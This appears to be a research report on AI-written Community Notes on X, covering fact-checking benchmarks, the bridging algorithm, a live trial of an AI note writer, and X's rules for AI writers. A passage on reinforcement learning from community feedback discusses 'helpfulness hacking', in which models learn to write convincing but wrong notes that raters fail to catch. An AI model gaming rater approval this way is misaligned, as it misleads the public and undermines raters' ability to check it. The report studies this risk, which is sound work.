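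The strongest evidence that a good score can reflect real ability comes from a test in which the models could not have read the fact-checks in training and a date limit kept the answers out of their searches. Searching clearly helped the models, and the claims covered dozens of languages and included images and videos.

The test is still easier than live work in some respects. Fact-checkers publish very few articles about true claims, so Rothermel and colleagues had language models write corrected versions of false ones. These corrected claims make up about half of the benchmark. They may be wordier than real posts, although the researchers found no sign that systems were exploiting this. Four language models assigned the labels by reading the fact-checkers' articles, and their combined labels matched human judgements on 97.5% of a sample of 204 claims.

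These choices can change a system's score considerably. DEFAME with Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.2% on VeriTaS and 63.6% on the 154 claims chosen by He and colleagues. The second set excluded claims that models could check from memory, and about a fifth of its claims had the label "not enough evidence". Both figures are correct, but a developer who saw only one would judge the system very differently depending on which it was.

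Benchmarks also help researchers find out why a system fails. They can keep the claims fixed and change only the evidence or the judge, which nobody can do with a live post after people have reacted to it. A test like VeriTaS is an easy way to reject weak systems before they reach the public. LOKI, a specialised fact-checking system, scored between 42.5% and 54.8% on VeriTaS, depending on the model, while the same models with a simple search tool scored between 87.2% and 90.5%.

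### Labels that people dispute

AVeriTeC's first two annotators disagreed about the verdict on roughly a quarter of the claims in the final dataset, which leaves out claims on which later annotators disagreed again. VeriTaS likewise drops claims when the outputs of its four labelling models differ too much. Excluding these claims makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes some of the claims that people would argue about most on a live platform.

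Even so, some labels contain errors. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* examines 40 predictions scored as wrong across its four datasets. Two Claude models independently judged whether the system or the label was at fault, and both attributed 38% of the cases to a mistaken or debatable label. In one SciFact case, the claim said that a protein "regulates" inflammation, while the research abstract said that it "modulates" inflammation. The label was "supported", but the system answered that there was not enough information.

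The two Claude models agreed with each other only moderately, so the 38% is a rough figure. The researchers recommend treating differences of less than about five points as possible noise. This threshold is sensible for systems tested in separate studies, but probably too strict for two versions of one system tested on the same claims, because a bad label will often affect both.

### What a platform needs from a score

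Accuracy treats "correcting" a true post and failing to correct a false one as equal errors, but VeriTaS can distinguish them. Systems rate each claim from −1 (compromised) to +1 (intact), and the benchmark squares the difference from the reference rating. A complete reversal therefore gives an error of 4, while answering "uncertain" about a clearly true claim gives an error of 1.

On intact claims, Gemini 3 Flash had an average error of 0.371 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.161. If all of that error came from complete reversals, Gemini would wrongly reject about nine in every 100 intact claims and Claude about four. Gemini was slightly better on compromised claims (0.173 against 0.202) and in overall accuracy, but a platform where most posts are true would probably still prefer Claude. Rothermel and colleagues suggest an average error of 0.1 across all claims as the limit for acceptable fact-checking.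 The best system they tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with search, had 0.183.

VeriTaS does not grade evidence, so a correct rating with a broken link gets full marks. The AVeriTeC score does grade evidence, but by how closely it resembles what annotators found, not by whether a reader could check it. Neither benchmark tests whether people with opposing views would rate the resulting note helpful.

Benchmarks also supply the claims that systems check. An AI note writer on X has to decide which posts to examine and whether a note is worth writing, and readers may share a post thousands of times in the meantime. The 2025 competition's one-minute limit covered only the time a system spent on a claim after receiving it.

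## What it means for a crowd to rate a note helpful

A new post on X has no reference answer, so the bridging algorithm uses only volunteers' ratings to give each note a helpfulness score. X shows the note to everyone if the score is high enough.

### The formula

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the core of the algorithm while they worked at Twitter. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0 (the current version counts "somewhat helpful" as 0.5). The algorithm predicts each rating as a sum:

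predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall mean reflects how readily contributors in general rate notes helpful. Leniency is how far one contributor departs from that mean, so a "helpful" rating from someone who rates nearly every note helpful adds little.

A rater's viewpoint is a positive or negative number that the algorithm infers from past ratings. Li and Bakker report that negative numbers broadly correspond to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters. Each note also has a viewpoint on the same scale. The algorithm multiplies the rater's number by the note's, and the product is positive when the signs match and negative when they differ, so this term accounts for approval that comes from a shared viewpoint. A note's helpfulness score is the approval that the other terms don't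 explain.

The algorithm starts with only the ratings and adjusts all the other numbers until its predictions fit those ratings as closely as possible. Laprevotte (2026) reports in *Needs More Ratings* that it now covers about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters and runs every hour. To be rated helpful, a note must score at least 0.40, have a viewpoint number between −0.5 and 0.5, and meet several smaller conditions.

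### Why one side's approval is not enough

Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, every rater has average leniency, and viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Eighty raters at +1 call a note helpful (1), and 20 at −1 call it not helpful (0). If the note's viewpoint is 0.5, the formula predicts these ratings exactly without the helpfulness score, so the score stays at about zero even though 80% of raters approved. If all 100 had called the note helpful, no note viewpoint could have explained both groups' ratings, and the score would have been close to 0.5.

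If only the 80 raters at +1 have rated the note, their approval could reflect either its quality or their shared viewpoint. The algorithm divides the extra approval between the two by penalizing large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness scores as for viewpoints. In this example, it would attribute five-sixths of the extra approval to viewpoint and give the note a score of about 0.08.

X also has a filter for notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that such a note may have dozens of ratings, most of them positive, and still stay at "needs more ratings" in case raters from the other side later find it helpful.

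Wojcik and colleagues compared the formula with a simpler rule that picked notes with at least 84% "helpful" ratings. In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the formula were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for the simpler rule. The researchers selected the formula based on that survey, so the 41% may overstate its effect. In a second survey of 15,935 users, notes chosen by the formula reduced agreement by 26%.

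Approval from both sides does not have to be equal. In the second survey, nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

### Why few ratings lower a score

The penalty pulls every helpfulness score towards zero with the same force, however many ratings the note has. Each new rating adds evidence that can pull the other way, so notes with few ratings end up with lower scores. A simplified formula shows the effect:

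score = d × n/(n + 5)

Here d is the score a note would approach if similar ratings kept arriving, and n is the number of ratings. If two equally good notes both have d = 0.45, the one with 22 ratings scores 0.45 × 22/27 = 0.37 and the one with 51 scores 0.45 × 51/56 = 0.41, so only the second clears the threshold of 0.40. In Li and Bakker's live trial, 22 and 51 were the median numbers of ratings for AI and human notes, respectively.

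The constant 5 is illustrative. Laprevotte calculates that X's current settings imply a value of about 9, at which neither note would have enough ratings to be shown. Each would need 72, while a better note, with d = 0.60, would need 18.

Without the penalty, a handful of friends could get a note published. Wojcik and colleagues chose to miss some good notes in order to show fewer bad ones. But passing the threshold now depends on how many people rated a note as well as how much they liked it. A "helpful" rating can even lower a note's score. If the formula predicts 0.7 from a generous rater, a "helpful" rating from that person is only 0.3 above the prediction. A note right at the threshold needs a higher average than that, so its score falls below 0.40.

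Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that were stuck at "needs more ratings" and had failed only the 0.40 test in a reconstruction of X's main algorithm. About a third (178,783) had ratings that pointed to a score above 0.40 but were too few to reach it. Waiting would not have helped many of them, because 44.3% of those at least 180 days old had received no ratings from established contributors after the first day. X has partly addressed the problem with a second scoring model, introduced in late 2025, which can publish notes with fewer ratings.

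### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's own proposal, from November 2026, is to publish a note when its ratings are stronger than those of notes that X has already published. The rule describes each note with eight numbers, four for each side of the viewpoint scale: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with pronounced viewpoints. It publishes a note that meets four conditions:

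- The note does at least as well on all eight numbers as five notes that X previously rated helpful.
- No note that X rated not helpful does at least as well as this one on all eight.
- Its total support reaches a minimum, equivalent to about eight typical ratings.
- It would still pass if one more person rated it as unfavourably as the rule allows.

Only the ratings have to match a precedent. A note about vaccines can qualify by outdoing five notes about football.

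Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026 and compared the rule's decisions with X's. The study judged quality using ratings from contributors whom X had shown notes at random, because people who see a note in their own feed may already have a stake in the subject.

| | X's algorithms | Precedent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notes published | 91,670 | 105,019 |
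| Published by this system only | 22,596 | 35,945 |
| "Helpful" share of random raters' ratings on those notes | 86.5% | 85.8% |

Using the rule alongside X's algorithms would have increased the number of published notes by 39%. The rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster on notes that both systems published. The extra notes were slightly less popular than X's published notes overall, which had a "helpful" share of 90.8%. X's main algorithm had firmly rejected about a third of the extra notes.

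Lowering X's threshold to about 0.31 would have added a similar number of notes, with a "helpful" share of 83.8%. Lowering the threshold of X's second scoring model was a stronger alternative. Laprevotte compared the notes that only one of the two methods added, and those added by the second model scored 2.1 points higher.

In simulations, the rule also made it harder for manipulators to block notes but easier to promote them. A single established account could block 24.4% of the notes that X's main algorithm publishes, but only 5.6% with the rule added. Five coordinated accounts could get 17.7% of pending notes published, up from 4.0%. A stricter version of the rule reduced the last attack's success rate to 11.9% but added only 19,927 notes and was just ten minutes faster than X. A replay can't show how publishing a note earlier would have changed its later ratings.

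### Helpful and true

Laprevotte still measures a note's quality by whether people call it helpful. Three versions of the Fennbridge note show how poorly these ratings can reflect whether a note is true.

In the first, the note correctly cites the council's tree register, but residents who distrust the council dismiss the register as propaganda. They rate the note not helpful, its score stays near zero, and the public never sees it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation, raised this problem with the board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Its *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) suggests that a system that requires consensus may be unable to handle controversial content while keeping broad trust. This may be one reason so many false claims about the 2026 US midterms had no visible note.

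In the second case, the register's figure of 5,200 is the number of trees the council *plans* to plant, and the note's writer has misread the table. The link leads to an official page and the wording is neutral, so raters on both sides accept the note. The algorithm allows for differences of viewpoint, but it cannot detect a mistake that everyone shares. The 2022 version could make such mistakes harder to correct. It excluded raters whose early ratings matched the eventual outcome less than 66% of the time, which could include people who were often right when the majority was wrong.

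In the third, a resident jokes that the council has replaced every tree with a parking meter, and a note supplies accurate but unnecessary planting figures. AI writers seem prone to writing unnecessary notes. When raters in Li and Bakker's trial had reservations about a note, they ticked "not needed" in 36.6% of ratings of AI notes and 25.7% of ratings of human notes on the same posts. They ticked "incorrect" at similar rates (24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes).

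Baxter argues that people who usually disagree will support the same note only if it is very accurate. This argument works best for partisan errors, because one side has a reason to look for them. Neither side has much reason to check, for example, whether a column of figures means "planted" or "planned".

### How accurate are the notes?

Allen and others published the best-known audit in 2024. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that the team took a random sample of 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022, and that the reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that 97.5% of the notes were entirely accurate, 2% were partly accurate because they dealt with questions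 scientists still debated, and 0.5% (one note) were inaccurate. Because the sample was small, the true rate of full accuracy could be from about 94% to 99%. One of the audit's co-authors said the notes typically addressed obvious misinformation, so notes on harder subjects may contain more mistakes.

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) is less reassuring about health notes. It uses a language model to check whether a note's evidence is relevant, then whether the note is correct, and only then whether it is helpful. Among notes that people had judged helpful, the model's assessment differed on relevance in 11.7% of cases and on correctness in 14.0%. Some of these differences may be the model's errors, so the 14.0% figure does not measure how often the notes are wrong. Two experts reviewed 89 notes that people had judged helpful and the model had judged relevant but incorrect, to determine what had gone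 wrong in each.

Another way to look for mistakes is to see how often notes appear on true posts. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok to check. Visible notes appeared on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Even if Grok's verdicts were right, the notes on accurate posts were not necessarily wrong, because 37.4% of them added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. Raters were also more divided over notes on accurate posts, calling them helpful in 47.8% of ratings, compared with 54.7% for notes on inaccurate ones.

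No comparable expert audit of AI-written notes appears to exist. The notes in the 2024 audit predate the first AI writer by almost two years. Miller and colleagues cite that audit as evidence that Community Notes are accurate, but their evaluation of AI notes measures ratings, speed and views. R Street's "verdict success rate" likewise counts a note as a success if raters found it helpful.

The gap matters because eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes at X, replied that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", which concerns helpfulness.

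Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note that placed a September 2025 incident after Donald Trump's presidency had "ended in January 2021", which apparently left out his second term. Raters correctly kept that note from the public. They also never approved an AI note claiming that news footage of a large protest in Boston was from 2017, when it was from October 2025. But contributors can see and share a note before the algorithm has reached a decision. Screenshots of the Boston draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the false claim in a post he later deleted.

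### People as the gate, and models that learn from them

Li and colleagues argue for human raters mainly on grounds of trust. Large parts of the public distrust professional fact-checkers, and they could also distrust corrections that a company's model both wrote and approved. Putting all notes in one pool also lets human and AI notes compete, and people can still write about things the models miss. This is a good argument for the system's legitimacy, but it supports accuracy only as far as raters notice mistakes.

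Li and colleagues also propose using the ratings to train the models that write notes, an approach they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Like the Supernotes jury, it predicts how different raters would respond to a draft and uses those predictions to calculate an expected helpfulness score. The jury uses the scores only to choose among finished drafts, while this approach uses them as a reward to train the writing model to produce higher-scoring notes. X has since trained a model for its Community Writer on what raters had found helpful.

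Li and colleagues worry that models could write persuasive but wrong notes, a problem they call "helpfulness hacking". A model might learn that a calm tone and an official-looking link earn high ratings whether or not the link supports the note. More capable models could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, making their errors harder for raters to spot. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect on maths problems. After a small model had trained on preferred responses, raters, most of them language models, caught fewer of its wrong answers. Li and colleagues also expect that training on the score alone would produce bland notes, written mainly to avoid offending anyone.

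They offer several remedies. AI could assist raters, with one model criticizing a note and checking its sources while another defends it, so that the rater judges an argument instead of starting from scratch. Raters could also explain their objections in their own words, because a model learns more from "The cited figure is out of date" than from a low score. To counter blandness, developers could reward notes that try a new style or line of research as well as notes with high expected scores.

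The paper proposes these ideas for research but does not test them. The debate between models would help only if the attacking model found the flaw and volunteers took the time to read the exchange. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the assisting models could make the same mistakes as the writers. Better ratings alone would not show that training had worked as intended, because helpfulness hacking would raise them too. To tell the difference, someone would have to check a random sample of AI-written notes against the facts, as the 2024 audit did for notes on vaccines.

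## A three-month live trial of one AI note writer

X publishes the notes and ratings from Community Notes, so anyone who runs an AI note writer can compare its notes with human ones on the same posts. Li and Bakker, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did this with a writer they built. Between 1 November 2025 and 31 January 2026, it published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave the two sets of notes 108,169 ratings.

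### How the writer worked

The writer could not pick any post it liked. During the trial, X gave AI writers only English-language posts on which enough users had requested a note. For each post, the program collected the text, the time of posting, any images or video thumbnails, and any other post that it quoted or replied to. It then went through four steps:

1. **Search.** Grok-4-fast, a version of X's own model, looks for signs that the account is a parody and reads the top replies to see how people understood the post. It then searches the web and X for evidence, with instructions to include left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Li and Bakker chose Grok because it can find posts on X and interpret video.
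2. **Decide.** GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, chooses one of three answers: write a note, no note needed, or not enough evidence.
3. **Write.** If the answer is to write, GPT-5-mini drafts a note of under 280 characters that cites at least one of the sources.
4. **Check.** Software tests the links and the length. A small classifier from X then predicts whether raters will think that the note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.

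Under the instructions for the second step, the model should decline if the post is mostly opinion, if its claims are accurate, if it is a joke that the people replying have understood as one, or if the model is unsure. It rejected 29.0% of posts as not needing a note and another 6.9% for lack of evidence.

Under these rules, the joke about Fennbridge replacing every tree with a parking meter should get no note if the people replying are laughing along. If many of them are furious with the council, a note might be justified.

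### More human notes reached the public

In the raw results, 240 of the human notes (18.02%) were rated helpful, compared with 211 of the AI notes (13.07%). The helpful human notes also reached that rating sooner, in a median of 5.90 hours against 7.38 for the AI notes. But raters rejected only 1.12% of the AI notes, compared with 4.13% of the human notes, and the average helpfulness scores were almost the same (0.25 for AI and 0.24 for human notes).

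The human notes on these posts were unusually successful. R Street found that only 8.9% of human notes across the platform were rated helpful between September 2025 and March 2026. Posts with many requests probably contain clearer errors and attract more raters. This helps explain why the AI writer did worse than people on the same posts but still had a higher success rate than 84.7% of individual human writers. Many human writers have written only a few notes, but the AI writer also had a higher success rate than 78.4% of those with at least 30.

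A comparison of success rates also leaves out the 783 of the 1,597 posts on which people wrote no notes. Li and Bakker's percentages imply that about 100 of the AI writer's 211 successful notes were on these posts, although other AI writers may have covered some of those posts too.

### The cost of arriving late

People can write a note as soon as they see a misleading post, but the AI writer had to wait for users to request one. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes are visible for longer and appear higher in the list shown to raters, so more raters have the chance to see them. The median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

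X's algorithm holds down the scores of notes with few ratings, so some AI notes may have failed because they were written too late to get many ratings. Li and Bakker tested this by comparing only notes with a minimum number of ratings, and then only notes written at about the same time. The table shows the share of notes rated helpful.

| Notes compared | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% of 1,614 | 18.0% of 1,332 |
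| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% of 1,127 | 20.9% of 1,146 |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% of 680 | 27.0% of 858 |
| At least 50 ratings | 29.4% of 466 | 28.8% of 676 |
| Written within an hour of each other | 21.6% of 190 | 22.8% of 215 |

The gap disappears among notes with at least 30 ratings, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a high number of ratings may be a result of success as well as a cause. Once a note is rated helpful, everyone can see it, which probably brings in more ratings. The 30-rating minimum excluded 58% of the AI notes but only 21 of the 211 successful ones. It excluded 36% of the human notes, so it removed a larger share of the AI writer's failures than of the human writers'. When Li and Bakker applied the same minimum to posts with both kinds of note, the human notes were slightly ahead again (27.0% against 23.9%), though that difference could be due to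 chance.

The comparison of notes written within an hour of each other is more convincing. The AI and human notes had similar numbers of ratings (medians of 54 and 57) and similar success rates, which suggests that late submission caused much of the original gap. But only 190 AI notes had a human note close enough in time, so the true success rates could still differ by several points in either direction.

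### Comparing individual ratings

Li and Bakker's main analysis avoids the problem with scores by using individual ratings, on the same 0-to-1 scale as X's algorithm. A statistical model estimates how much higher AI notes were rated than human notes, after adjusting for each rater's viewpoint and leniency and for variation between notes. For a rater in the middle of the viewpoint scale, the expected rating was 0.785 for a human note and 0.104 higher for an AI note.

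The advantage depends on the rater's viewpoint, *v*, which is negative for left-leaning raters and positive for right-leaning ones:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087*v* − 0.190*v*²

The advantage is 0.100 at −0.5, almost the same as in the middle, but only 0.013 at +0.5. The formula predicts higher ratings for human notes above about +0.55 and, on the left, beyond about −1. The formula fits one smooth curve to all the raters, so its predictions are least reliable at the extremes.

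Li and Bakker also divided the raters into three groups, counting those between −0.15 and 0.15 as neutral. The table shows the average share of a note's ratings that were "helpful".

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

On simple averages, AI notes did better in all three groups. When Li and Bakker replaced the curve in their statistical model with the three groups, the advantage was 0.095 among left-leaning raters, 0.098 among neutral raters and 0.012 among right-leaning raters. The simple averages may show a larger gap on the right because they give a note with one right-leaning rating as much weight as a note with hundreds. The evidence for an advantage is strong among left-leaning and neutral raters but weak among right-leaning ones. This limits how much the advantage can help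 AI notes reach the public, because X's algorithm selects for approval from both sides.

Analyzing individual ratings removes the penalty for having few of them, but the raters of the two kinds of note may still differ. Volunteers choose what to rate, and those who arrive in the first hour may differ from those who arrive the next day. When Li and Bakker added the time between each note and each of its ratings to their statistical model, the AI notes' advantage barely changed (0.105). The posts with only an AI note might also have been easier, but the advantage was still 0.096 on the 814 posts with both kinds, so easier posts can explain little of it.

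### The same raters on every note

The other main analysis compares the notes' helpfulness scores at equal exposure. For each post, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on it. That left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts. When they reran X's algorithm on these ratings alone, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

After Miller and colleagues allowed for differences between posts, the gap between the AI and human notes' scores was 0.019. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the score of 0.40 that a note needs to be shown. Under the recalculated scores, 2.40% of the AI notes and 1.89% of the human notes would have been rated helpful, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both percentages are very low because the notes had only about eight ratings each, and Miller and colleagues say a note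 needs at least ten in practice.

Li and Bakker found that people who rated every note on a post were similar to other raters in viewpoint and in how readily they called notes helpful, and that the 663 posts covered a similar mix of topics to the full set. These raters could still differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read. Most of the human notes appeared before the AI notes, so some raters may have learned the facts from a human note before they judged the AI one.

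The most direct comparison uses the 21,978 cases in which one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71.0% of these cases, the person gave both notes the same rating. The AI note got the higher rating in 54.4% of the rest. That means the AI note rated higher in about 16% of all cases and the human note in about 13%.

With only three possible ratings, many small preferences become ties. Even so, the advantage is much smaller than in the controlled studies of Supernotes and GitSearch, where judges preferred the AI notes in 69–75% of comparisons. Those systems worked differently and handled different posts, so the type of study may not be the only reason for the difference.

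The result also depends on how the comparisons are counted. Li and Bakker compared 1,020 pairs of AI and human notes on the same posts, using the scores X's algorithm gave them during the trial. The AI note scored higher in 52.3% of the pairs. But a post with five human notes counts as five pairs, and some of those notes may be weak late additions. When every post had equal weight, the AI writer's share fell to 46.4%, with a margin of error from 42.8% to 50.1%. These scores still include the penalty for late submission, so the lower figure doesn't show that the human notes were better. But it suggests that averaging over all the human notes overstates the AI writer's performance, since a post needs only one good note.

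### Sources and style

The AI notes were longer, averaging 36 words against 27, and had slightly more links (1.51 against 1.23). The two groups also used different sources. This table shows the share of notes that cited each one.

| Source | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on X | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| Reuters | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Wikipedia | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| BBC | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Snopes | 3.9% | 0.7% |
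| Grok's answers on X | 0.4% | 2.6% |

Raters ticked "good sources" more often for the AI notes. This may reflect the instructions about outlets in the search step, so another AI writer's results could differ. Some notes cite Snopes, a fact-checking site, which means professionals had already investigated some of the claims. Using their work is legitimate on a live platform, but it makes the task easier than checking a new claim. The last row of the table shows that a few of the "human" notes relied on a language model.

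Style and number of links explain only a small part of the AI notes' higher ratings. When Li and Bakker controlled for length, links, reading difficulty, emotional tone and rudeness, the AI advantage fell from 0.104 to 0.088. Human notes with more links tended to get better ratings, but AI notes with more links did not. Human notes that linked to X posts also tended to get better ratings. Those links often led to the original source of a claim or picture, which can settle a dispute about where it came from, but Li and Bakker do not claim that the links caused the better ratings.

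### Where the advantage was largest

The AI advantage was 0.127 on posts with only text, 0.108 on posts with images and 0.086 on posts with video. It varied more by topic, and these are six of the 11 categories:

| Topic | AI advantage |
|---|---|
| Health and medicine | 0.170 |
| Conspiracy theories and pseudoscience | 0.145 |
| Politics and elections | 0.113 |
| Wars and international affairs | 0.074 |
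| Celebrities, entertainment and viral posts | 0.070 |
| AI-generated content | 0.031 |

Li and Bakker suggest that the writer did best on topics with many authoritative sources, such as health. Its advantage on posts with AI-generated pictures was too small to distinguish from zero, and it had no specialised tool for recognising them. Li and Bakker expect that reverse image search or a digital watermark detector would help.

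The exact order of the topics is uncertain. The true figure for health could be from about 0.07 to 0.27, and the estimate fell to 0.117 when Li and Bakker used only posts with both kinds of note. Chance could also explain the small differences between text, images and video.

### Notes on jokes and opinions

Raters called the AI writer's notes "not needed" in 36.6% of critical ratings, compared with 25.7% for human notes. R Street also found a higher rate for AI notes when it examined 24 AI writers. "Not needed" was the most common reason for rating their notes not helpful, and raters gave it in 50.6% of such ratings, compared with 42.4% for human notes.

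R Street describes several rejected notes in which the AI writer accurately stated a fact that the post did not depend on. One identified where a meme character came from, although the post was a joke about pop culture. Another stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, when the post was about what people had discussed there. A third gave the exact source of a viral clip that was obviously entertainment.

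X's setup of the system may be part of the cause. AI writers can submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading, while people can also add context to posts they consider accurate. But developers can reduce the problem. R Street cites the creator of an early AI writer, who said its first version produced too many poor notes. A stronger filter for satire and rhetoric improved its results.

The percentages also overstate the problem in Li and Bakker's trial, because they cover only critical ratings, and AI notes received fewer of those than human notes did. If the complaint was equally common among critics of every viewpoint, right-leaning raters called AI notes unnecessary in about 10% of all their ratings and human notes in about 8%. The figures would be about 7% and 8% for left-leaning raters, and about 4% and 6% for neutral raters. By this rough calculation, raters were not much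 more likely to call AI notes unnecessary than human notes, and they made fewer complaints of other kinds about AI notes.

Some raters may also have ticked "not needed" because an earlier human note had already addressed the post. These cases can't be distinguished by the tag alone from notes on jokes, opinions or accurate posts.

### The posts it left alone

A writer can avoid unnecessary notes by declining more posts, but it will then miss some that need one. Li and Bakker checked what happened to the posts that their writer had declined:

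| Reason for declining | Received a human note | Received a human note rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| No note needed | 38.6% | 7.8% |
| Not enough evidence | 45.1% | 12.2% |

By the raters' standard, the AI writer was wrong to dismiss at least 7.8% of the posts in the first row. It still showed some ability to tell which posts needed notes. People wrote 240 successful notes on the posts where it did write, covering at most 15% of those posts, about twice the share among the posts it dismissed. The comparison is imperfect because some posts without a successful note may have needed one, but nobody wrote it or too few people rated it.

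The AI writer often lacked evidence because its search was limited. People later wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts it had declined for lack of evidence, and on 73% of those about AI-generated content, but on only 33% of those about politics and elections. Someone who watched the match or recognised the original picture may have had evidence that the AI's searches missed.

### Other explanations for the higher ratings

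Submitting late reduced the AI notes' exposure, but it may also have improved their content. By the time the AI writer searched, news organisations had had longer to report on the subject, and people had replied to the post. The search step used those replies partly as a source of ideas about what to check. A human note written in the first few minutes had neither advantage. Adjusting for exposure does not remove this benefit, so the main results may overstate how much better the AI writer would be than human writers if both wrote at the same time.

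Comparing notes written close together in time partly addresses this concern. Among notes written within 30 minutes of each other, AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.28 and human notes 0.24. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from only 102 AI notes and 116 human ones. Among notes written within 60 minutes of each other, the averages were 0.28 and 0.25, a difference that could be due to chance.

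The AI writer also partly determined which posts were compared. It wrote notes only on posts for which it had found enough evidence, while the trial included whatever people had written on those posts, with no similar filter. The sports posts it declined therefore don't count against it in the ratings. Restricting the analysis to posts with both kinds of note doesn't solve this problem, since the AI writer had chosen those posts too.

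Those posts are also a small and unusual subset of the posts people write notes on. During the same three months, people wrote notes on 119,526 posts that this AI writer did not annotate. Li and Bakker compared the posts it did annotate with a sample of 1,628 English-language posts from that group. Video appeared in 41–49% of the posts with an AI note and 26% of the sample. Conspiracy theories made up about 5% of the posts with an AI note and 1% of the sample. The higher ratings therefore apply to posts that many users had already flagged and that the writer considered checkable.

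Raters also knew which notes came from AI because, as Miller and colleagues describe, purple text on the rating form identifies them. Experiments elsewhere have found mixed effects from such labels. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, with or without a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the range. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages were about equally persuasive whether the label named an AI model, a human expert or nobody.

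If raters on X reacted like the British participants, the label would have lowered the ratings of AI notes, and their advantage would have been larger without it. But volunteers on X, unlike participants in the experiment, can ignore a note. If people who distrust AI tend to skip labelled notes, the remaining raters would be more favourable, and the advantage would look larger than it is. The trial had no unlabelled AI notes, so it can't show which effect was stronger.

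Finally, the trial's results apply to one system, which combined Grok-4-fast, GPT-5-mini and instructions to decline when unsure. Li and Bakker studied their own writer because they could document every step and publish the code, and they expect other writers to have different strengths. R Street's data support that expectation, since performance differed widely among the 24 AI accounts. A better model might improve the results, and a looser rule about when to write could easily make them worse.

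## AI note writing across the whole platform

Li and Bakker ran one AI writer among a few dozen. AI writers' wider effect on Community Notes depends on X's rules about who may write, which posts each writer sees and how many notes it may submit. Miller and colleagues explain these rules and report results for 2–29 June 2026. They belong to X's Community Notes team, which designed the interface and also runs the Community Writer, the AI writer that uses the interface most.

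### Admission

Raters don't see a new AI writer's notes until its 50 most recent ones pass three automatic checks:

- At least 95% of the notes have links that open.
- A classifier finds no harassment or abuse in at least 98% of them.
- At least 30% score above the weakest fifth of notes that raters have found helpful, and no more than 30% score below the weakest twentieth. The scores come from ClaimOpinion, the classifier that Li and Bakker's writer also used to predict raters' reactions.

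None of these checks tests whether a note is true or whether the linked page supports it. They also exclude few writers. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, five failed the ClaimOpinion check, 13 never submitted 50 notes, and 15 passed but published nothing. The other 32 accounts published notes, and 19 of those accounts were still active.

### Feeds

People can write a note on any post, but AI writers choose posts from four feeds. A post enters the largest feed on weak evidence that users doubt it, such as someone asking Grok whether it is true. It moves into smaller feeds as users request notes on it. Requests from people whose earlier requests led to helpful notes count for more.

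| Feed | Evidence of demand | Posts per day | Median age of posts | Share of posts with a helpful human note that the feed included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests (strongest demand) | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | One indirect sign | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

A tenth of the posts in the XXL feed arrive within nine minutes of publication, so a writer can start early. But most posts in the feed need no note, so the writer has to be selective. Even this feed misses more than a quarter of the posts on which people wrote a successful note.

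Every AI writer can use the Small feed. To use a larger feed, a writer must have written at least 100 notes, with no more than 10% rated not helpful and a "hit rate" of at least 5%. For the XXL feed, its helpful notes must also outnumber its rejected ones by at least 100 over the past 90 days.

### Quotas

X calculates the hit rate as follows:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

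Undecided notes are those that need more ratings. A hit rate of 5% allows a writer 15 notes a day, 10% allows 50, 15% allows 200, and 20% or more allows the maximum of 500. A writer that raised its hit rate from 10% to 20% could therefore increase its net gain from five helpful notes a day to 100.

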